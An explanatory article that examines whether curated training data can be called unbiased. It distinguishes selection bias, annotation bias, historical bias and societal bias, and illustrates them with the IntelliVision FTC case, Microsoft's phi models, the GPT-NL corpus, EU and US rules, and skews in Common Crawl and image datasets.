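# Selection and annotation bias in training datasets, and the claim that curated data is unbiased

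## What do selection bias, annotation bias and "unbiased" data mean?

Machine learning models, including the language models behind chatbots, learn from a training dataset of example texts, images or records. Developers rarely use everything they can find. They choose sources, discard material they consider poor or harmful, check and label the rest, and sometimes adjust the proportions. This work is commonly called curation, and the people who do it sometimes describe the result as unbiased. That claim is hard to assess because researchers use "bias" to mean at least four different things, and curation affects each of them differently.

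### From source to model

Suppose a company wants a model to flag toxic comments on internet forums. To build the dataset, it first chooses which forums, languages and years to include. A crawler, a program that downloads web pages automatically, then copies the public comments but misses any that are behind a login or no longer online. It also collects nothing from people who never post online.

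The next step is filtering. A quality filter is a rule or classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) that keeps the documents it scores as good enough for training. A harm filter removes content that a word list or classifier flags as toxic, hateful or sexual. Our company would leave out the harm filter because it needs toxic comments as training data, but developers of general language models often use both. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), a paper on a toxicity classifier that developers have used as a harm filter, stresses that filtering happens before any model exists, so the model can't learn from text the classifier wrongly removes.

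The company then pays a group of people, its annotator pool, to label each surviving comment as toxic or not. Toxicity is a construct, meaning that it can't be observed directly the way a word count can, so the label stands in for it. Usually several annotators read each comment and some disagree, so the company combines their answers into one aggregated label, often by majority vote. Many researchers call this the "gold" label or "ground truth". Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *Data and its (dis)contents*, prefer "target label", because the model is trained to predict these labels and they need not be objective or match reality.

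In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. (Language models train mostly on text without annotators, and the "label" for each passage is the next word. Human judgements come later, as preference data, which record which of several model answers people prefer.) Ordinary training does not correct bias introduced in the earlier steps. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary "perfect" model that makes no errors on a biased training dataset. The model still reflects the bias, and testing it on more data of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

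### Four things called bias

Selection bias is a systematic difference between a dataset's contents and what it should represent, caused by how items entered the dataset. A dataset of forum comments has this bias if most of the comments come from young men in large cities but the finished model will screen comments by everyone.

A label may also fail to measure the construct it stands for. Annotation bias is a systematic skew in labels that comes from who did the labelling, what they were asked, or how their answers were combined. The same kind of error arises without annotators when a dataset uses a measurable proxy in place of the construct. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses American health programmes that use the cost of care as a proxy to find the patients with the greatest care needs. Two equally sick patients with different access to doctors will have different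 costs, so the label would be wrong even if the sample of patients were flawless.

Selection bias and annotation bias should be distinguished because fixing one does not fix the other. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates this with two hypothetical engineers. The first has built a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles. She adds photographs of women until there are as many as of men, and the detector improves. The second predicts job candidates' suitability from ratings that people gave to earlier candidates. He also adds many more women but sees no change, because the new records contain the same skewed ratings.

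Accurate data can still reflect an unequal world. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) imagine that we could measure crime perfectly. The data would have no statistical bias in sampling or measurement, but they would still reflect the social conditions behind crime rates, including society's choice of what to define as a crime. Suresh and Guttag call this kind of harm "historical bias", which can arise even with perfect sampling and measurement.

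Finally, "bias" can mean a difference that someone judges unfair. From here on, "societal bias" means a systematic difference in how social groups are represented or treated that is judged unfair by a stated standard. Skewed samples, skewed labels and accurate records can all produce it, but they do not always do so. For example, a collection of prostate scans contains no women, and no one considers that unfair. Mitchell and colleagues define societal bias as "objectionable social structures" that the data represent, which combines what the data record with an objection to it. The two should be kept separate, because the objection depends on a view of how things ought to be and cannot be settled by checking the record against the facts.

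Other authors categorize bias differently. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) separates "sampling bias" (some groups are over- or underrepresented) from "selection bias" (only certain types of data get in), and it lists historical bias under data curation. In classical statistics, bias is a property of an estimator, not of data. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, complain that dataset makers often use "diversity", "bias" and "quality" without defining them, as if the meaning were self-evident. "Unbiased" on its own could mean that the sample matches some population, that the labels measure what they are meant to measure, or that no group has grounds for complaint, and a dataset can meet one of these conditions while failing the other two.

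### Representative of whom?

Selection bias can only be judged against a reference population, meaning the people, texts or situations that the dataset should represent. Suppose a developer assembles a corpus of English text whose writers match the adult population of the United States by age, sex, education, region and ethnicity. For a product that only American adults will use, this is about as representative as a text corpus gets. If the developer then releases the product worldwide, the same corpus is no longer representative, because it contains almost nothing by the many people in India or Nigeria who write in English, and its descriptions of ordinary life are American throughout. Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019) make the same point about models in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, writing that one model may have selection bias for one application and not for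 another. Data can also become unrepresentative over time. Suresh and Guttag point out that data representative of Boston thirty years ago probably do not reflect the city today.

Even when the population is settled, "representative" can mean different things. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) contrasts a miniature, in which every subgroup has the same share as in the population, with coverage, which requires some items from every relevant subgroup but doesn't fix their shares. These goals can conflict. In a miniature of 10,000 documents, a group that makes up 1% of the population supplies 100, which may be too few for a model to learn how its members write. If a developer adds 900 more from that group, coverage improves but the dataset is no longer a miniature. By the formal definition below, the developer has deliberately introduced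 a selection bias, possibly for good reason.

### The definitions in symbols

Write x for an item, such as a comment, and y for its label. Let p(x, y) stand for how often each combination of item and label occurs in the reference population. A dataset has selection bias when

p(x, y | included) ≠ p(x, y)

where the bar means "given that": the left side describes only those items that got in. This is the form that Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, use. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, shows where the difference comes from:

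p(x, y | included) = p(x, y) × P(included | x, y) / P(included)

The two distributions match if and only if every kind of item has the same chance of inclusion. When the chances are unequal, collecting more data the same way doesn't reduce the skew, so a billion documents are as skewed as a thousand.

The formula also gives a remedy. If the probabilities of inclusion are known, each item can be weighted in proportion to P(included) / P(included | x, y), so that items less likely to be included count for more. Cortes and colleagues prove that these weights, if exact, remove the selection bias on average. In practice, people have to estimate the weights. The proof also requires that every kind of item had a nonzero chance of inclusion, so weighting can't correct for a filter that removed a kind of text completely, because no examples of it remain.

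To define annotation bias, let c(x) be the true value of the construct for item x, and let E[y | x] be the expected label, meaning the average label the process would give x if it were repeated endlessly with fresh annotators from the same pool. Annotation bias is a systematic difference between E[y | x] and c(x), either across the whole dataset or for the items of some group. Jacobs and Wallach compare two ways of measuring height to show what makes an error systematic. When height is measured with a ruler, small errors occur in both directions and cancel out over many readings. Heights that people report on dating websites tend to be too high, by more for men than for women, so collecting more reports doesn't cancel the error.

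Suppose that 10% of the comments from each of two groups, A and B, are actually toxic, but annotators mark 12% of A's comments and 20% of B's as toxic. A model that fits these labels well will classify B's comments as toxic far more often than A's.

Using c(x) assumes that each comment has a true degree of toxicity, but people disagree about what toxicity is. Jacobs and Wallach call such constructs "essentially contested" and recommend stating explicitly which understanding a measurement uses. A finding of annotation bias therefore always depends on how the construct is defined, much as a finding of selection bias depends on the population.

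Because nobody can observe c(x) directly, dataset makers often report how well the annotators agree. The usual measure for two annotators is Cohen's kappa, κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed share of agreement and Pe is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025, *Measuring agreement among several raters*). *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an example in which two obstetricians agree on 85% of fetal heart-rate traces where chance alone would give 52%, so kappa is 0.33 / 0.48, or 0.69. A high kappa does not rule out annotation bias, because annotators who all misread a dialect in the same way will agree perfectly.

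### What a filter does to a group's share

Unequal chances of inclusion are easiest to see in a filter, where a group's retention rate is the share of its items that the filter keeps. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) write r for a disadvantaged group's retention rate and call 1 − r the "underrepresentation factor", which is 1 when none of the group remains.

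Suppose members of group A wrote 900 of 1,000 documents and members of group B wrote the other 100. A filter keeps 30% of A's documents and 20% of B's. That leaves 270 from A and 20 from B, so B's share falls from 10% to 6.9% (20/290).

In general, a group's new share equals its old share times its own retention rate divided by the overall retention rate, here 10% × 20/29, or 6.9%. For a given starting mix, the new shares depend only on the ratio between the groups' retention rates, so a filter that keeps 3% of A's documents and 2% of B's would also leave B with 6.9%. The effect compounds when filters are applied in sequence. A second filter with the original rates would cut the 270 and 20 documents to 81 and 4, and B's share to 4.7%.

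The weights from the previous section can undo the change in shares. After the first filter, each surviving B document counts 0.29/0.20 = 1.45 times and each A document 0.29/0.30, or about 0.97 times, which brings B back to 10%. But this fully corrects the dataset only if the filter removed B's documents at random. If it removed mainly those in dialect, dialect is still underrepresented within B, because the weights increase the count of every surviving B document equally.

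A gap in retention rates does not prove that the filter made mistakes, either, because more of B's documents may have been spam. The original 10% is not a neutral baseline, since the choice of sources and the crawler had already affected which 1,000 documents were collected. The calculation measures only how one step affected one group.

### When the sample is faithful

Suppose the sample matches its population and the labels capture their construct. In a table by Shah and colleagues that crosses the quality of the sample with the quality of the labels, the entry for this case is "no bias". That is correct for selection and annotation bias, but it doesn't settle whether the data is satisfactory.

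Suresh and Guttag give the example of an image search for "CEO". In 2018, women were 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies. A collection of images in which 5% of the chief executives are women would be a faithful sample of that group. One person may want the search to show this share because it is true. Another may want half of the images to show women, so that children who use the search don't learn that the job belongs to men. A third may want something in between, such as the share of women among senior managers. Counting more chief executives would not settle which of them is right. A collection with more than 5% women has a selection bias relative to actual chief executives, so no collection can satisfy both the first person and the second.

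Shah and colleagues build this choice into their definitions by measuring bias against an "ideal distribution" that the researcher specifies for the application. This ideal may differ from the current distribution. Where people cannot agree on an ideal, Shah and colleagues suggest agreeing only on a direction of change, such as towards a more even use of "he" and "she" for computer scientists.

By contrast, *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) argues that a prediction model should capture existing inequality accurately, so that a decision-maker can see it and write a rule to offset it. This argument is strong for loans, because predicting repayment and deciding to lend are separate steps, and a bank that alters the prediction can no longer see the inequality it wanted to correct. The argument is much weaker for an image search or a chatbot, where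 the user sees the model's output directly and there is no later decision in which someone could correct it. A developer who leaves the 5% unchanged is therefore also choosing what to show.

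## Who says that curated data is unbiased, and what would have to be true?

Companies, researchers and governments make claims of varying strength about curated data. IntelliVision, a Californian company that sells facial recognition software, made the strongest. From late 2018 to early 2024, its website advertised "zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces". The company also said it had used "multi-ethnic and gender datasets to ensure no built-in bias". In both statements, it gave its training data as the reason to believe the software was unbiased.

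### The IntelliVision case

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, brought a case against IntelliVision in December 2024. In its complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the FTC alleged that the company had no tests to support its claim of zero bias. Results published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency that tests facial recognition, showed that the error rates of IntelliVision's algorithms differed by sex and region of birth. IntelliVision had also trained its software on images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images, not on "millions of faces".

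Variants of a photograph can train software to handle different lighting or angles, but they add no new people. If only 500 of a dataset's 100,000 people came from West Africa, twenty variants of one photograph of each would give 10,000 images of the same 500 faces.

IntelliVision settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC approved the final order 5–0 in January 2025. Under the order, IntelliVision may not misrepresent its software's accuracy or how its performance compares across genders, ethnicities and skin tones. It also may not claim a lack of bias unless it has "competent and reliable testing" to support the claim. The order lasts 20 years, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. It sets no standard for training data, so even if IntelliVision assembled a perfectly balanced dataset, it would still have to test the software before advertising it as unbiased.

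The case also left open what "bias" means. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the charge but noted that bias could mean unequal error rates between groups, or could depend on whether the developers intended to discriminate or how carefully they avoided artificial disparities in training. Because IntelliVision didn't define the word, Ferguson argued, it needed evidence for every meaning a reasonable customer might take from it. Careful curation would be good evidence of the developers' diligence, but little evidence about error rates.

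### Microsoft's phi models

In 2023 Microsoft made the more modest claim that curated data had made its phi series of small language models less toxic and less biased. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (Li, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) describes one of these models, phi-1.5. Other language models wrote most of its training text, in the style of textbooks and on 20,000 chosen topics. The only part that people had written was filtered computer code. Li and colleagues credit "the absence of web data" for reducing toxic and biased output.

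Li and colleagues' main evidence comes from hand-grading models' answers to 86 prompts designed to provoke toxic responses. Phi-1.5 failed on 34, against 54 for Llama2-7B and 50 for Falcon-7B, two larger models trained mainly on web text. They add that phi-1.5 "is not immune". The gap is large, but it is weak evidence that the training data caused it, because the models also differ in size and design. Li and colleagues had also trained a version of phi-1.5 on filtered web data alone, which would have been a much better comparison, but they give no results for it on these prompts.

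Microsoft Research's *Phi-2*, which announced the next model in December 2023, again credited "our tailored data curation technique". The evidence this time came from ToxiGen, a benchmark of toxic and harmless sentences about 13 demographic groups. A model scores well if it gives the toxic sentences a lower probability than the harmless ones. Phi-2 scored better than Llama-7B for every group, though the older phi-1.5 scored better than both. But toxicity is only one part of societal bias. A model could avoid insulting anyone and still refer to every nurse as a woman. Microsoft's model card, also titled *Phi-2*, is more cautious and warns that the model is "not entirely free from societal biases".

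Later tests by outside researchers gave mixed results. Several used BBQ, a benchmark of short passages about people from different groups, each followed by a question. Some passages are ambiguous, so the only correct answer is that the question can't be answered from the passage. Jha, Kabra and Reddy (*Biased or Flawed?*, 2024) tested Phi-2 and four other models on the questions about nationality. Phi-2 answered 1.94% of the ambiguous ones correctly, the lowest score of the five. It gave the stereotyped answer 21.5% of the time, more often than three of the other four models and above the average of 18.5%.

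Jha and colleagues blame poor reading comprehension more than learned bias, because most of the wrong answers matched no stereotype and the models also failed on ordinary questions the text didn't answer. This explanation fits Phi-2 less well than the group as a whole. Phi-2 got 32% of the ordinary unanswerable questions right, the best of the five models, so poor comprehension alone doesn't explain why it came last on the questions about nationality.

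*Beyond Bias Scores* (2025), a paper on small language models, is more favourable to the Phi series. It reports that Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-4-mini spread their answers evenly over the options A, B and C, and treats this as a sign that they handle ambiguity well. An even spread shows that a model doesn't favour one position, but it doesn't rule out stereotyped answers, which could appear in any position. Microsoft had also trained these versions to follow instructions, so the result can't be attributed to data curation alone.

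The larger Phi-4 still shows some bias on BBQ, but how much depends on the prompt's wording. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) used 22 combinations of prompt wording and a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is the fairest. For gender identity, Phi-4 scored 0 with every wording when the passage was ambiguous, but between 0.095 and 0.182 when the passage contained the answer. For age, its scores on ambiguous passages ranged from 0.050 to 0.178, so two testers who each tried only one wording could report biases that differ by more than a factor of three.

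### The GPT-NL corpus

van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, only express a hope. They built a collection of Dutch and other texts for training GPT-NL, a language model that the Dutch government funds. By choosing mostly curated and moderated sources, they write, "we hope to reduce the amount of harmful bias".

They left out Reddit and nearly all of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. For each source they considered, they ran a sample through their filters and read examples by hand, especially those near the threshold for removal. They then removed harmful language from the full source and rated the remaining risk, so that riskier sources would generally count for less in training. They made an exception for historical archives, keeping them despite "a lot of harmful content" for what they record about Dutch culture.

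Van Oort and colleagues expect language models to be biased because, they say, any large corpus underrepresents many demographic groups. Choosing moderated sources doesn't obviously fix this. Municipal council documents supply 14.1 billion of the corpus's 36.4 billion Dutch tokens (words or pieces of words), or 39%, and much of the rest comes from parliament, the courts and government announcements. To add more varied authors, van Oort and colleagues included 6.2 billion tokens of YouTube transcripts, but a program translated these from English and Spanish, so they contain little evidence of how people in the Netherlands speak. The paper reports no bias test of a model trained on the corpus, so it doesn't show whether choosing moderated sources reduced bias.

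### What dataset makers measure

Missing evidence is common in research too. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 135 image and text datasets that their makers had presented as more diverse. The makers explicitly justified the need for diverse data in only 52.9% of cases and gave details of quality control in 56.3%. In 74.8%, they did not discuss the limitations of their collection method.

Even when makers measured diversity, they measured different things. For example, of two datasets described as having "diverse" weather, one sorted it into nine categories and the other into three. Some makers assumed that a larger dataset must be more diverse. Others treated diversity as a cure for bias, such as by collecting articles from many news publications to reduce bias in text summaries. Zhao and colleagues argue that size, diversity and bias are separate properties, and that a maker should define and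 check each one.

The makers of 48.5% of the datasets offered a trained model's performance as evidence. Zhao and colleagues object that a model can perform better by learning a shortcut, even if the data is no more diverse. IntelliVision had made the opposite inference, from its data to its software. Evidence about a model and evidence about its dataset are both useful, but neither can replace the other.

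Zhao and colleagues recommend a procedure from the social sciences, in which researchers define the property, choose an observable indicator of it, and then check that the measurement works. They apply this to Segment Anything, a dataset of 11 million images whose makers describe it as geographically diverse. The makers used software to infer each photograph's country from its caption, then counted images by country. Such software can confuse the country of Georgia with the American state. Zhao and colleagues suggest also comparing how objects look in different regions, since that variation is one reason to want geographic diversity. Someone who calls a dataset unbiased could follow the same steps, starting by stating which meaning of "bias" they intend.

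### What governments ask for

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act regulates training data but doesn't require it to be unbiased. It applies only to high-risk AI systems, which include many used for recruitment and credit scoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, the training, validation and testing datasets for these systems must be "relevant" and "sufficiently representative". They must also be free of errors and complete, but only "to the best extent possible" and "in view of the intended purpose". A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, applies the same standard to labels.

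These qualifiers were added during drafting. The Commission's original proposal required data to be representative, free of errors and complete. A later draft required datasets to be "appropriately vetted for errors", as the law firm Baker Botts noted in *Preparing for the EU AI Act*. The summary on the Commission's website still leaves out the qualifiers, but includes a notice that summaries are not legally binding.

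Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" what they find. A new Article 4a lets them process sensitive personal data for this purpose under strict conditions. Developers must also state what they assume the data "are supposed to measure and represent", which amounts to naming the construct and the reference population. Article 10 sets no numerical limit on how much bias may remain.

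None of these duties applies yet. The European Union postponed them in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). In the amendment's preamble, the European Union cites delays to the technical standards that would help developers comply.

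The US government applies the word "unbiased" to what models produce rather than to their training data. In Memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), the director of the White House budget office, sets out two principles for federal agencies buying language models. "Truth-seeking" means that models should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that models should not favour "ideological dogmas", and that developers should not intentionally build partisan judgements into the outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

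Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies so that contracts include these principles. The memorandum lapses after two years unless the director extends it. Sellers must provide a "model, system, and/or data card", so a description of the data is optional. Agencies can also ask about training methods and the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. The memorandum sets no standard for the contents of a training dataset, and it mainly addresses political slant, which is only part of what "societal bias" covers here.

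### The argument for curated data

The strongest argument that curation produces unbiased data and models has four premises:

1. Societal bias enters a model through identifiable faults in its training dataset, which are either bad items or gaps.
2. Vetting finds these faults, so that curators can remove the bad items and fill the gaps.
3. Vetting adds no skew of its own.
4. A model trained on the resulting dataset inherits no societal bias.

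If all four premises are true, the conclusion follows. The argument is plausible because clear examples support each premise. A curator can recognise and delete a racist insult, and a smile detector trained on too few photographs of women may improve when more are added.

Researchers could test whether bias always comes from identifiable faults by removing every item that reviewers object to and looking for patterns of bias in the rest. In the earlier example of an image search for "CEO", no single photograph is faulty, and the curator would have to state what the results should look like before calling the shortage of women a gap.

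Testing whether vetting finds a dataset's faults takes two kinds of evidence, one for bad items and one for gaps. To check for bad items, people who did not do the vetting, including members of the groups concerned, could label a random sample of accepted and rejected items. Researchers could then count, for each group, the bad items that vetting missed and the good items it wrongly rejected. They cannot find gaps by reading the dataset, so they also need outside information about the reference population, such as a census or a survey of which languages and dialects people use.

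Researchers can test the premise that vetting adds no skew by measuring how much of each group's data a filter keeps, and by giving the same items to different annotator pools. Van Oort and colleagues, themselves curators, warn that a language filter may score Dutch dialects as "less Dutch" and discard them more often, which is one reason they adjust the thresholds for each source.

Vetting by language models raises a similar concern. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote the synthetic part of Phi-2's data and GPT-4 assessed the web pages. Phi-2 may misunderstand informal English and slang, according to its model card. The first report on the Phi series, *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), had already raised the concern that models used to curate data for later models may be biased. Van Oort and colleagues in turn used a Phi model, Phi-4, to rephrase facts from the database Wikidata as more natural Dutch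 sentences for the GPT-NL corpus.

The best way to test whether a model trained on vetted data inherits no bias would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on the vetted dataset and one on the original, and compare how they treat each group. The comparison should use several prompt wordings, given how much Phi-4's scores varied. Even a good result would apply only to the model as tested. According to the preamble to the EU's amendment, the actions of deployers, the organisations that put a system to use, can also cause harmful biases.

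Microsoft and van Oort and colleagues claim only that curated data is *less* biased, which requires only that vetting remove more bias than it adds. But comparing the two requires a common measure of bias. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 passages about some group, 100 of them hateful, and a filter removes 90 of the hateful passages along with 360 of the 900 harmless ones. The hateful share falls from 10% to 1.8% (10/550), while the number of passages about the group falls by 45%. Someone worried about insults would call the filtered dataset less biased, but someone worried about underrepresentation might call it more biased.

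## How does the choice of sources decide who appears in a dataset?

Many people are missing from the collected material before anyone filters or annotates it. Some never write online, and others write on pages that no crawler found or that the developers chose not to use.

### Wikipedia, books and Reddit

Developers of early language models relied heavily on a few sources that they considered well written. For GPT-2, released in 2019, OpenAI collected the web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. That collection isn't available, so other researchers built a copy called OpenWebText. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, found that 1% of OpenWebText's 311,000 domains supplied 75% of its documents, and that the BBC and The Guardian supplied 3%. Reddit users had chosen the pages, and in 2016, 71% of Reddit users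 were male and 59% were aged 18 to 29. Journalists at British and American news outlets had written many of the pages.

Wikipedia's editors are disproportionately men and less likely to come from rural areas, even though anyone can edit the site. Seven of the ten people the English edition mentions most are US presidents, and only one of the ten, Queen Victoria, is a woman. Book collections are skewed too. BookCorpus, which Google used to train its model BERT, consists of 7,185 self-published novels.

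Developers now draw on far more websites than OpenWebText contains, so its figures are mainly of historical interest. But the sources they used to favour still influence datasets, because many developers use them as examples of good writing when building quality filters, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.

### Which pages a crawler finds

Much of the text in current training datasets comes from the public archive that the non-profit Common Crawl has been building since 2008. Common Crawl's main engineer rejects the description people sometimes give of this archive as the entire web, calling it "absolutely not true" in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024).

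Since the crawler can't copy everything, it needs a rule for which sites to visit and how many pages to take from each. Common Crawl bases this mainly on harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily a reader could reach a site by following links. For a site x, it is

H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x)

where the sum runs over every other site y, and d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. Each site that links directly to x adds 1, each site two links away adds 1/2, and a site with no route to x adds nothing. A national newspaper scores highly because thousands of sites link to it. A forum for speakers of a minority language may score poorly however good its posts are. Baack concludes that the crawler is less likely to include sites related to "digitally marginalized communities".

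In a simulated crawl, ranking sites by links made the collection less varied without reliably improving its quality. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026), a study for the Common Crawl Foundation, simulated a crawler that could fetch only 10% of the available pages. Visiting sites in order of link centrality yielded between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as visiting them in random order, depending on which classifier judged the pages. It also roughly halved the number of top-level domains (endings such as .com or .ke) in the result.

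Ostendorff proposes fetching three pages from each site, scoring them with a quality classifier, and then fetching more from the sites that score well. In simulations, this collected up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages as crawling every site to the same depth. But the classifier would then affect which pages are crawled as well as which are kept. If it scored a community's way of writing too low, the crawler would never fetch most of that community's pages, and loosening the filter later would not recover them.

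Logins also keep much of social media out of Common Crawl, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out. Facebook and The New York Times block it from most or all of their pages, according to Baack. Someone who writes only in private Facebook groups therefore doesn't appear in the archive, while a public blogger may appear many times.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also run their own crawlers. Outsiders don't know how these crawlers discover pages or which ones they fetch first (Orr, 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*). Researchers can measure skews only in open collections, and the companies' private collections may have different skews.

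### The geography and languages of web text

Common Crawl publishes the share of its pages under each top-level domain. In early 2026, European domains such as .de and .fr accounted for 29.7%, Asian ones for 8.9%, South American ones for 3.0% and African ones for 0.6%. These figures are incomplete because 45% of pages are on .com or .net domains and could come from anywhere. A Nigerian newspaper with a .com address, for example, isn't counted under Africa.

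*FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) used clues from throughout each web address to match more pages to a region. It covered all 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public training datasets, but could assign a region to only 25.6% of them. Among these, the amount of text per region varied more than a hundredfold. English in the United Kingdom, the largest combination of language and country, had 1.33 billion documents, while Chichewa in Malawi had 546.

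A large count can also be misleading. Al Ghussin and colleagues examined nearly 6,000 combinations more closely, and in 34% of them, more than half of the documents came from a single domain. In 83 combinations, every document came from one domain, typically a multilingual portal or a site full of machine translations. A dataset can therefore appear to cover a region while containing almost nothing that people there wrote. The researchers warn that their labels describe web addresses, not where authors live.

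An audit's own sampling can also make a dataset appear to have a gap that isn't there. In an earlier version of their analysis, Al Ghussin and colleagues seemed to find that the data lacked whole areas of Caribbean culture. But their sample had shrunk the English part of the data about fiftyfold, and much of the Caribbean material is in English. The gap disappeared when they repeated the analysis on the full data.

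How skewed Common Crawl's mix of languages appears depends on which estimate of the web's languages it is compared with. English makes up 45.1% of its text and Chinese 5.2%, according to *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026). W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites, which would make it slightly underrepresented in Common Crawl. But OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet, estimates that 20% of web pages are in English and 19% are in Chinese. By that estimate, Common Crawl has more than twice the web's share of English and about a quarter of its share of Chinese. The estimates may differ partly because W3Techs counts websites and OBDILCI counts pages.

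Neither source reflects how many people speak a language. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) points out that Javanese has 68 million speakers but almost no presence on the platforms that supply training data, while Icelandic has 350,000 speakers and a substantial presence. Even a dataset that copied the entire web would therefore underrepresent Javanese speakers.

Common Crawl (2024) acknowledges that its data "has always been biased towards English content" and has asked volunteers for links to pages in other languages. Vaughan, an engineer there, reports that 67 people have helped add more than 4,700 links to the crawler's starting list. Each link can lead the crawler to many more pages, but the archive grows by 3 to 5 billion pages a month, so the effect may be small.

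Datasets also favor some varieties of English over others. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compared 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as words ending in "-ize" and "-ise", in six training datasets. The American form's average share of each pair's uses ranged from 73% in Wikipedia to 87% in BookCorpus. They treat an even split as neutral, which is debatable. The United States has about five times as many people as the United Kingdom, so an American share of about 83% would be proportionate if those two countries were the reference population. The case for a skew is stronger if the reference population includes India, Nigeria and other countries where schools and governments adopted British conventions.

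### The geography of images

Image datasets have similar skews. *No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) examined ImageNet and Open Images, two collections often used to train image classifiers. Of the pictures the researchers could trace to a country, about 45% in ImageNet and 32% in Open Images came from the United States. China and India, the two most populous countries, each supplied only 1% to 2% of either dataset. These figures are approximate, because the researchers could trace only about 2 million of the 9 million pictures in Open Images, and the rest may have a different mix.

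Researchers asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find pictures of bridegrooms from their own communities. A classifier trained on ImageNet often labelled these pictures "chain mail", a kind of armour.

The choice of categories can also skew a dataset. Jays live on several continents, but 62% of the pictures in ImageNet's jay category show the blue jay, a North American species, according to *Bugs in the Data* (2022).

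Much larger datasets still have this imbalance. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) studied three collections of captioned web images, including an English part of Re-LAION, a successor to the dataset behind early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The study used a language model to find place names in captions that mentioned any of 20 common things, such as houses, roads and wedding dresses. Of the captions that named a place, 48% referred to the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, 3.8% to African countries and 1.8% to South American ones. More than half of the captions named no place, so the origin of those images is unknown.

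A country's number of images in Re-LAION correlated strongly with the size of its economy (0.84) but only weakly with its population (0.26). Population is not the right standard for every subject, since a landlocked country should have no pictures of beaches, so Basu and colleagues also compared the image counts for eight subjects with real-world figures for each country. On average, about a third of countries had fewer than two-thirds of the images these figures would imply.

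Adding languages changes which countries appear. South America's share was 1.8% in English captions and 26.4% in Spanish ones. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) found a similar effect in WIT, a dataset of Wikipedia images and text, where the US share of country references was 20.0% in English and 8.5% in a mix of French, German, Spanish and Japanese. Collecting text in more languages is therefore an effective way to reduce this skew, though it favours the countries where those languages are spoken.

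More images of a country don't necessarily show more of what it is like. Norway appears more often than Mexico in Re-LAION, but its images are less varied and mostly show mountains, scenery and bridges.

### Hand-annotated and scraped images compared

If curation removed these skews, a hand-annotated dataset should be more balanced than one scraped from the web. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023) compares one of each. The scraped dataset, Google Conceptual Captions, pairs 3.3 million web images with the descriptions that websites had attached to them. Its makers removed pornography but did not balance who appears. Garcia and colleagues paid annotators to record the apparent gender and skin tone of people in a sample of the images, then compared the results with earlier annotations of MSCOCO, the hand-annotated dataset.

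| | Conceptual Captions (scraped) | MSCOCO (hand-annotated) |
|---|---|---|
| Men / women | 63.6% / 35.1% | 47.4% / 23.7% |
| Gap in percentage points | 28.5 | 23.7 |
| Men per woman | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Lighter / darker skin | 79.7% / 15.7% | 61% / 8.1% |
| Gap in percentage points | 64.0 | 52.9 |
| Lighter per darker | 5.1 | 7.5 |

Garcia and colleagues conclude from the gaps in percentage points that the scraped dataset is less balanced, but the ratios suggest it is more balanced. The two measures give different results because the MSCOCO percentages add up to only about 70%, and the remaining people have no clear gender or skin tone. A large unclassified group shrinks the gap in points even if the balance among everyone else stays the same.

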